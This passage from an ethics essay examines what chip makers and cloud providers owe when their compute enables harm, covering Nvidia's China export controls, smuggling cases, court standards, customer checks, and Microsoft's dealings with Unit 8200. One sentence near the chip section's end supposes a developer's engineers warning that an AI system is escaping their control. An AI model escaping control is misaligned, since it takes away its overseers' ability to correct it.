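Replaceability weakens a supplier's duty when the substitute is real, equally dangerous and available at about the same time, and when refusing would mean losing something worthwhile. A university laboratory that wants to release a small model for translating medical leaflets may know that criminals already have several stronger ones. Withholding the model would deprive patients of something useful and protect hardly anyone. Like Susan when she can save two strangers, the laboratory has a good reason to go ahead and little reason not to.

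The argument is much weaker for a supplier that knows what a customer intends and has only money to gain. Suppose the cloud provider discovers that the group is preparing to attack the hospital, but keeps renting it servers because any other provider would take its business. The provider is then like Jim shooting the villager for jellybeans. It is also probably not replaceable, because besides closing the account it can warn the hospital and the police, which a provider that knew nothing about the group could not do.

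Some suppliers go further and argue that they should make the sale because a worse supplier would otherwise make it. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines the version that British politicians have used to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. They argue that selling the weapons puts Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm the Saudis do with them. Unlike the ordinary replaceability argument, this one works only if the sale makes a difference for the better. A cloud provider that monitors its customers could likewise argue that they would otherwise go to a careless competitor. But it would have to use its influence over them and be willing to suspend an account when it finds signs of abuse. A developer that releases weights can't easily make this argument, since it gives up most of its influence over users when it uploads the model.

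Replaceability has the least effect on what a supplier owes afterwards. On Barry's view, Susan owes Sally compensation even if Susan was justified in adding her waste. If criminals used a developer's model to shut down the hospital, the patient's family has a claim on that developer to help put things right, but not on rivals whose models the criminals didn't use.

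## What do chip makers owe?

The chip maker is the supplier furthest from the attack on the hospital. After the maker sold the chip, a server company built it into a machine, the cloud provider bought the machine and rented out time on it, and the criminals lied to get an account and then chose a target. AI chips, often called GPUs because they began as graphics processors for video games, do one kind of arithmetic very fast, and the arithmetic is the same whether the customer is forecasting the weather, reading X-rays or attacking a hospital. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, but nobody knows how to build a chip that refuses harmful calculations. The maker also can't easily get a chip back after selling it.

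A chip maker seems to owe more than a steelmaker. Very few companies can make leading AI chips, and Nvidia, an American company, dominates the market. The orders are also large. In one smuggling case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, and the developers of leading models buy far more than that. A chip maker can find out a good deal about customers of that size if it wants to, because they have names, addresses and banks.

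A chip maker stays involved after the sale, since buyers rely on it for software and sometimes for engineers. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Nvidia staff had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that China's military later used those models. He accepted that nothing public had pointed to military use when Nvidia helped. If so, Nvidia was more like the shop assistant who sells a gun than the friend who lends one for a robbery. Still, an engineer who works on a customer's training run learns far more about the customer than a salesperson does. If the engineer finds evidence of a harmful purpose, the company can stop helping, even though it can't take back the chips.

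### What the United States allows, and what has reached China

Governments have already tried to decide whom chip makers may supply. The table uses the timelines in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sweeping limits on sales of advanced chips to China |
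| 2023 | Limits extended to chips designed to fall just below the first thresholds, and to Chinese companies' branches abroad |
| January 2025 | Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement |
| May 2025 | Trump administration says it won't enforce that requirement |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers become possible, case by case |
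| November 2026 | New limits on renting out chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres |

The H200 was a strong chip but no longer Nvidia's best. Under the January 2026 policy, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and independent testers in the United States had to check the chips. The US government collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

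Approvals far exceeded deliveries. According to Head Topics, House committee figures show that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It let in a limited number of the US chips in August, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

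Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason.

Before the November rule, a Chinese company could rent American chips in Singapore or Malaysia and use them from China. The rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips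 sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there.

Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which had yet to pass. One would give Congress more control over chip exports, one would require a way to check where exported chips are, and one would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

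### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that America gains by selling to China. In his written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the country is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". In April he had told an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Developers who learn to work with one company's chips and software find it expensive to switch, so selling to them now keeps them dependent later. If American companies refuse to sell, Chinese ones get the customers and the money for research.

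Huang has also played down military use. In a CNN interview in July 2025, he said that Americans needn't worry about China's armed forces building on American chips, because they couldn't rely on a supply that Washington might cut off at any time. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about dependence. If the risk of being cut off deters Chinese generals, it should also worry Chinese officials planning a national industry, and Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it does. Both claims could be true of different buyers, since companies may take risks that an army won't, but then the sales give America less leverage over the Chinese state than Huang's argument needs.

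The opponents' best argument also rests on the chips being useful for almost anything. A chip that can train a shopping assistant can also train a targeting system, so a buyer's civilian business doesn't assure the seller that the chips won't have military uses. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had met no American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in South-East Asia to speed up their work. Other critics add that chips are scarce. Eastland describes a bill by Senator Jim Banks that would have let American companies buy advanced chips before they went to China. Nvidia lobbied to remove it from last year's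 defence act.

Both sides mostly argue about American power, but whether Nvidia enables harm depends on who gets hurt. A Chinese hospital that buys H200s to read scans wrongs nobody, even if its purchase slightly narrows America's lead. A police force that wants them to track a persecuted minority would be a bad customer even if its government were an American ally. Export controls sort buyers largely by nationality because officials can check where a company has its headquarters much more easily than what it will do. That may be good policy, and a seller has reason to obey it, but it is only a rough guide to which buyers a chip maker should refuse.

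### Would other chips fill the gap?

There is evidence that foreign suppliers fill part of the gap when American exports are restricted. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He also recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, and that foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites with no American parts. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, concluded in August that Chinese chips already led their home market.

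But American controls may not have caused Huawei's growth, because Beijing was holding back American chips at the same time. The number of chips also doesn't measure their quality. If Huawei could make as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, American approval would have changed little. But Washington approved nearly 900,000 American chips over six months, more than Huawei shipped in an overlapping six months. If they had all arrived, they would have added greatly to China's supply unless buyers had cancelled a similar number of Chinese orders.

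Smuggling provides better evidence, because people don't usually forge shipping papers and risk 20 years in prison for something they could easily buy legally. A company with plenty of equally good chips at home would also have little reason to rent them in Malaysia. These buyers evidently thought American chips were worth the trouble, whether because they were better, because Chinese chips were in short supply, or because the buyers had already written their software for Nvidia's. So refusing a sale probably does slow the buyer down, though for some uses the delay may be short. The replaceability argument therefore gives Nvidia a partial excuse at most, and the excuse is weakest for its best chips, which have the fewest substitutes.

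### Smuggled chips, and what Nvidia had reason to know

Smuggling cases vary in how far they implicate the suppliers at the start of the chain. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a Californian businessman, with sending more than $300 million of restricted hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government after giving manufacturers papers that named users in Malaysia and Singapore. The 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator then wrote to a Malaysian official that all of them had gone on to China. If the allegations are true, the manufacturers were deceived, though a phone call to the supposed users might have revealed it.

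In March, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over servers worth about $2.5 billion. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure. *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. The charge doesn't show that Nvidia knew, since an employee who smuggles is cheating his company. But a company whose staff handle such valuable goods should be prepared for some of them to be tempted to smuggle.

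The hardest case for Nvidia is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia says that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, well over a year before the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. At the December hearing, Huang said that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments but "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, which was the right response to a customer that seemed to resist inspection. Huang also admitted to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive that he had not disclosed to Nvidia's board. A seller in that position is badly placed to judge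 whether the customer is honest.

Huang conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips into China, but said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In his written statement, he said he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to anyone it *believed* was diverting them. Even if this is true, it doesn't address what Nvidia should have suspected. After a closed session with Huang, Representative Brian Mast accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The same report says investigators have sent Nvidia subpoenas but don't regard it as a target.

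### What a court would require

American courts set a high bar for treating a manufacturer as a party to its customers' crimes. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Mexican government accused seven American gun makers of aiding and abetting the illegal sales through which their guns reached drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but makes an exception for a maker that knowingly breaks the laws on selling guns. Mexico argued that helping dealers sell guns illegally fell under this exception.

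In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against the gun makers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that people aid and abet a crime only if they take part in it wanting it to happen, and act to make it succeed. An ordinary merchant isn't liable merely because he knows that some of his customers will misuse what they buy. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers assisted, nor named the crooked dealers. The makers supplied those dealers mostly through wholesalers and treated them no better than honest ones. Mexico also complained that the makers had failed to supervise dealers and had designed guns that cartels liked. The Court regarded the lack of supervision as a failure to act, and noted that law-abiding people liked the guns too.

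A chip maker would usually pass this test easily. No special law protects it, but it too sells a legal product, often through other companies, and can seldom tell which sale led to a particular harm. Lui's suppliers would not be liable if he lied to them. A supplier is more likely to be liable when the order itself reveals the customer's illegal purpose. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug company that kept sending a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need, and encouraged him with discounts for large orders. Restricted chips are more like morphine than sugar, because few buyers have a use for thousands of them and a seller can reasonably ask what they are for.

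I think morality should require less than the Court did before finding a chip maker at fault. The Court was deciding whether to treat a maker as a participant in someone else's crime, and a heavy penalty calls for a demanding test. A seller can do wrong without being a participant. Sue doesn't want Bill to be hurt when she takes the rock away, but she should have looked to see who was at the bottom of the hill. The Court's distinction between acts and failures to act also helps the chip maker less when the question is moral, because a maker that skips a check and ships the chips has supplied a stranger as well as failing to supervise him.

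Export law shows that a stricter standard is workable. Under the November rule, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries. If its operator can't or won't say, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms face an even stricter standard. Unless the designer is on an approved list, the law presumes that its advanced chips fall under the controls, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to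 rebut that presumption.

A stricter standard also harms honest customers. A data centre operator in Malaysia now has to wait for a licence because other people smuggled chips through the country. If chip makers had to refuse every customer anyone suspected, they would probably turn away people with unfamiliar names or from distrusted countries. So suspicion should lead first to questions, and to refusal only when the answers are missing or don't make sense. A few days of questions is a small burden for an order worth millions of dollars.

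### Is a licence enough?

Huang leaves foreign policy to the government and says Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. This position has some merit. A private company that decided for itself which countries may have powerful computers would hold power that nobody elected it to hold, and officials have intelligence that it lacks. If the government has reviewed and approved a sale, the seller has better evidence that the sale is safe than it could gather itself.

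The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully officials looked. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, reports that the head of the export-control agency pressed his staff to approve the H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Nvidia also lobbied for those sales for months, and Banks said at the hearing that it had spent $5 million fighting his bill. A company may lobby for a policy, but it can't then present that policy as a neutral judgment. A licence also permits a sale without requiring it, and Nvidia gave up licensed sales in November when no rule obliged it to.

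The halt also gives some idea of how much a refusal costs. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports Kress's reply that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting. She had reason to reassure investors, but if she was right, Nvidia can turn one buyer away and sell to the next, so it would be hard to argue that refusing would be ruinous. That could change in a year when chips are plentiful.

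### Finding out where the chips are

A maker that can't recall a chip may still be able to learn where it went. In November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, and that it would inspect some shipments after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the nearly 900,000 that Washington approved for Chinese companies alone. World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that a small program on the customer's server collects information about the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The program has no satellite tracker or remote off switch. A smuggler would presumably not install it, but the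 chips would then be missing from the records, and someone could ask the buyer to account for them.

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, could go further by requiring exported chips to verify their location. In the strictest version, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner unless he copies the secret key that identifies the chip and answers from somewhere closer.

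Nvidia's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. If Foster's account is accurate, Nvidia can't use its association's doubts as an excuse.

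The bill has weaknesses too. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would let the government settle for "periodic" inspections, which give a dishonest owner time to move chips around. Rehman adds that it allows up to a year before any mechanism becomes compulsory. Chip makers could adopt one before the deadline.

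### Careless developers

Everything so far concerns buyers who lie, smuggle or intend harm. In the runaway case, the buyer is a legal company that operates openly and pays its bills but skips its safety tests. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre would need a licence to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese shopping company, unless the chips ran product recommendations, which are exempt. The rule doesn't require an American company buying 100,000 chips to be careful with what it builds.

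A duty to refuse careless developers is harder to defend than a duty to refuse smugglers. A false shipping address is a plain fact, but experts disagree about how much testing is enough, and chip makers have no special skill in judging that. Nvidia also invests in other technology companies, some of which compete with one another. A seller with a stake in one developer shouldn't judge whether that developer's rivals are too reckless to supply. And a company that tests carefully when it buys its chips may stop doing so two years later.

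But those investments also weaken the excuse of ignorance, since an investor can ask to see a developer's plans. And a chip maker with more orders than it can fill already chooses whom to serve first, so it could put developers that publish their tests, or let outsiders check them, ahead of those that refuse. The careless company might still get its chips, but later and with a reason to improve. This is a much smaller burden on the chip maker than refusing to sell, and it doesn't require the chip maker to settle arguments about safety by itself.

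### Which duties hold up

The best-supported duty is to stop supplying a buyer once the maker knows, or thinks it highly probable, that the buyer will use the chips to wrong people or pass them to someone who will. This duty covers software and engineers as well as chips, and it holds whether or not the sale is legal. The next best supported is the duty to find out who will really use a large order, and to hold the shipment until the answers make sense. Large orders are few and valuable enough for a maker to do this, and Megaspeed's unopened boxes are a good example of why it should. A duty to use location checks once they work is nearly as well supported, since the checks place little burden on honest buyers.

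I see much less support for a general duty to refuse a country's companies when the law allows the sale and nothing suggests that these particular buyers will hurt anyone. Governments should make that decision, and chip makers should inform them honestly. Nor is a chip maker responsible for every crime committed on its chips. There was no sign that the attack on the hospital was coming, so the chip maker could have prevented it only by selling to nobody. When a developer is careless, the chip maker should ask about testing, use the developer's place in the queue as leverage, and refuse to sell only when the evidence of recklessness is specific and serious, such as the developer's own engineers warning that a system is escaping their control.

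## What do cloud providers owe?

A chip maker delivers its product once, but a cloud provider supplies its customer continuously, and if it stops, whatever the customer runs on its machines stops too. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this makes cloud companies a more precise point of control than chip exports. An export licence settles in advance who may have the hardware, but a cloud provider can reduce or withdraw a customer's access as it learns more.

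A cloud provider knows who pays, how many machines they rent and for how long, how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them. It doesn't normally read the customer's programs or files. It is like a landlord who knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the tenant uses, but may not search the rooms. The provider may discover at any point in the contract that a customer is doing harm, and then has to decide whether to keep serving them.

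### Leaving the servers on

Foot held that keeping a harmful sequence going counts as doing harm, just as starting one does. Suppose the provider's security staff discover on Monday that the group is using its servers to lock the hospital's records, one department after another. They could close the account within minutes, but they leave it open until Friday because the group pays on time. Until Monday, the provider enabled harm without knowing it. After that, its conduct looks more like Sue giving the slowing cart another shove, since each day's computing carries the attack into another department.

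The provider might reply that it doesn't shove anything. The servers run automatically, and the staff only fail to switch them off, much as Sue fails to block the cart in Stay Back. But the cart has nothing to do with Sue, whereas the provider owns the servers and earns money from them. In a similar case of Quinn's, a train runs by itself towards a man trapped on the line. Someone on board could stop it, but lets it run because he wants it to reach its destination. Quinn thought this person does harm even though he does nothing, because the train is moving as he wants it to. The provider wants its servers to keep serving this customer, so on Quinn's view its inaction is no defence.

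A better reply for the provider is that the criminals still make the decisions. Sue's second shove reaches Bill without anyone else's help, but the provider's computing affects the hospital only through what the group does with it. On the definitions used here, the provider therefore still enables harm rather than doing it. But this hardly excuses a provider that knows what is happening and can stop it. The reply fails altogether if the group has launched a program that works through the hospital's departments without further instructions. No human choice then comes between the computing supplied on Tuesday and the damage done that day, so the provider sustains the harm in Foot's full sense.

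Closing the account isn't always the right response. If the group has already locked every record, closing it prevents nothing, and wiping the servers might destroy the keys that would unlock the files. In that case, the provider should preserve what is on the machines and call the hospital and the police.

### Services open to everyone

American courts tend to treat a company's failure to remove a customer as mere inaction. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*. On January 1, 2017, a gunman working for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that covers anyone who "aids and abets" a terrorist attack by knowingly giving substantial help. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had removed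 too little of its material.

The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They contrasted it with an older case about Linda Hamilton, whose partner, a burglar, killed a man during a break-in. Hamilton wasn't there, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing. But she kept the books and helped launder the proceeds, which assisted all his burglaries. A court held her liable for the death because it was a foreseeable result of such burglaries. The social media companies had done nothing special for ISIS. The Court described their relationship with it as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with more than a billion other users. It added that the family had identified no legal duty requiring such companies to cut off customers they know are using the service for crime, though it left open that one might exist in some situations.

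The U.S. Supreme Court was right to worry about a rule that would make phone companies liable for every drug deal arranged by phone. But a provider that knows which account is attacking the hospital is in a different position. Nobody alleged that ISIS had planned the nightclub attack on the defendants' platforms, whereas the hospital attack runs on the provider's own servers. The Court also held that the more direct the help is, the less evidence a court needs that the helper took part knowingly. It suggested that a company might be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something as dangerous as the morphine in the mail-order case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that the ruling was narrow because it rested on the allegations in two complaints, before anyone had gathered evidence.

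### Checking who the customer is

If a provider's duties depend so much on what it knows, it matters how hard it should try to find out. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, keep records and act against suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues propose something similar for the few cloud customers who rent enough compute to build a leading AI model. Put together, their checks would work like this:

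1. The provider picks out customers who want enough hardware to train such a model. In 2024 that meant tens of thousands of specialised chips joined by a fast network.
2. It checks their names, identity documents, company details, bank accounts and tax numbers, and the places they log in from. For a riskier customer, it also looks for the beneficial owner, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the business.
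3. The customer declares what it will use the machines for.
4. The provider compares that declaration with how the machines behave. Training a large model keeps the chips steadily busy and sends data between them in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet.
5. It works out how much compute the customer has used.
6. If something doesn't fit, it asks for an explanation and refers serious cases to a regulator. It keeps its detailed records private unless the law requires it to hand them over.

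A provider can carry out the fifth step with little more than its billing records. A leading chip in use in 2024 does very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 10,000 of them do about 10¹⁹. A customer who rents them for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the machines are running. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶, about four times as many.

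Under that order, the Commerce Department proposed in early 2024 that American providers identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export law has since moved somewhat in the same direction. The November 2026 rule applies at a far smaller scale. It makes chip suppliers ask who uses a foreign data centre, so a cloud company outside the United States may have to know its customers to buy chips.

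In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell say many cloud providers and chip sellers probably already screen buyers against the US Entity List, a trade blacklist. They suggest extending these checks to other people likely to misuse compute.

Rules that cover only the largest customers would not protect the hospital. If the criminal group rents eight chips for a month, it can do at most about 2 × 10²² calculations, roughly one five-thousandth of the 2023 threshold. The provider needs a different kind of check here, and a simple one would do, such as looking up whether the customer's business exists. It could ask for more evidence as the order grows, since a student who wants one chip for a weekend shouldn't have to be investigated.

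The scheme fits the runaway case much better. A careless company has no reason to use a false name, and a provider would almost certainly notice a training run of that size on its own machines. But the provider couldn't tell from the machines whether the company had tested the model. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody could verify such details without seeing the customer's code and data. The provider would have to ask for evidence, such as a report from an outside tester, before renting out the machines.

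### What the provider can't see

Customers can fake much of the information in the second step. A criminal or a sanctioned company can set up a shell company and have it sign the contract. Looking for beneficial owners helps, but a rich and patient customer can hide them behind several more companies. The bill is much harder to fake, because the customer needs the machines it pays for.

Customers can also stay below the threshold by splitting their work among providers, much as money launderers break a large transfer into small ones that banks don't have to report. If a developer rented a quarter of the compute it needed from each of four providers, none of them would see anything above the threshold unless they pooled their records. Splitting a training run this way was difficult with the methods of 2024, because developers had to train a large model on chips in one place. Splitting the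 work is far easier for someone who only wants to run a finished model, since each copy can work by itself.

Software that infers what a machine is doing makes mistakes. Heim and colleagues describe programs that distinguished between ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, in tests on tidier data than a real provider would have. If a provider used a program with the same error rate to look for 10 undeclared training runs among 10,000 large jobs, it would wrongly flag about 500 legitimate ones. That may be tolerable if the provider just asks those customers about their jobs, but not if it closes their accounts or calls in a regulator.

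A provider could see more by reading its customers' files, but these would include patients' records from every hospital that uses its servers. Collecting identity documents is also risky, since thieves may steal them and a repressive government may demand the names of dissidents. Providers therefore have good reason to ask for the most information from large companies, which have less privacy to lose than individuals. Engineers are also working on confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip could let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as what kind of data it used, without revealing the rest.

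### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft had to judge a customer whose identity it knew, Israel's defence ministry. It supplied the ministry with software, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on its Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) described this as a standard commercial relationship, under terms that forbid customers from using its services to harm people. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it also gave the government limited emergency help in rescuing hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

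The Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services in February 2025. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's role in the war in Gaza. On 15 May Microsoft said that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

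On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a much more specific accusation. As Human Rights Watch (2025) summarises it, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August Microsoft said its terms prohibited such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

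On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services, including some storage and AI services, for a unit within the ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said that Microsoft had never opened the customer's files and had worked from its own financial records, internal documents and messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises.

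Those promises explain why Microsoft didn't hear the calls. They are a weaker explanation for why it found nothing in May, because the evidence it reported in September came from its own business records, and it presumably held many of the same records in the spring. From February it had reason to ask why the ministry was storing so much, and from 6 August it had a detailed accusation to check. It then took 50 days to act. A company shouldn't cut off a customer over one news report, but if the report was right, the surveillance continued on Microsoft's servers while it investigated.

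The decision also shows that a provider can withdraw in part, since Microsoft left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a similar range of responses for AI developers, who can block certain users or limit their usage, remove features, forbid particular uses or shut down the whole model. It recommends that developers reserve the right to do these things in their contracts and arrange alternatives for customers whose work is critical to safety. A cloud provider could do the same, so that stopping a wrongdoer doesn't also cut off service to a clinic that shares the account.

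Microsoft's withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, and that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Because Smith's message was public, Amazon couldn't claim ignorance, as Microsoft once could, if it accepted the data. Quietly closing the accounts would not have had this effect. EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote to Amazon and Google to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. Google sent no substantive reply, and Amazon didn't acknowledge the letter.

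### Causing, contributing and being linked

Many of those promises refer to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't binding law, but Anderljung and Hazell note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all say the principles inform how they do business. The principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a human rights violation, and the company's responsibilities differ for each.

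| Involvement | What the company should do | A cloud provider's case | Nearest philosophical category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Stop, and help repair the harm | It secretly records its own users' calls | Doing harm |
| Contributing | Stop its part, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help repair the harm | It adapts its service for a police force that it knows is persecuting a minority | Enabling harm, with knowledge or carelessness |
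| Directly linked | Use its influence on the customer and consider leaving; it needn't repair the harm, but may help to | A customer secretly uses ordinary servers for persecution | Enabling harm innocently |

The Guiding Principles' categories only loosely match the philosophers'. A deceived provider enables harm just as a knowing one does, but the Guiding Principles distinguish the two largely by how the provider behaved, so they are a better guide to who owes compensation. They have no category for allowing harm. A company with no business connection to an abuse falls outside the Principles even if it could stop the abuse with a phone call, though most moral philosophers would say it ought to make the call.

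A company can also move from one row to another without doing anything new. The UN's human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank may go from being linked to a client's abuse to contributing to it if the bank learns that the abuse is continuing and, over time, fails to take reasonable steps against it. This is close to the conclusion about the provider that leaves the servers on from Monday to Friday.

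Microsoft's duties therefore depend on which row it belongs in. Access Now and other rights groups sent Microsoft a private letter, which they later published, and Human Rights Watch urged the company to avoid "contributing" to abuses. If Microsoft did contribute to abuses before September, ending the service was not enough, and it also owes something to the people whose calls were on its servers. If it was only linked to the abuses, it did roughly what the principles ask. The months between February and August, when Microsoft had grounds for suspicion but no proof, are the hardest to classify.

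### Systems built to order

Some victims of human rights abuses have sued suppliers for compensation in American courts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system called the Golden Shield to identify believers by their internet activity, that it had marketed its services to Chinese officials as useful for the campaign against them, and that its engineers in California had kept improving the system. Officials allegedly used the information to arrest and torture people. No trial has tested these claims. If they are true, Cisco tailored a product to the persecution, unlike a platform that treats all its users alike.

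The Court ruled only on who may sue, so it never decided whether Cisco had done wrong. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring claims in American courts over violations of international law. Six justices held that judges can't create new kinds of claim under it, because that is Congress's job and such cases interfere with foreign policy. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a claim against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and eight justices held that this doesn't cover people who merely help the torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points. She wrote that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated international law if the allegations were true.

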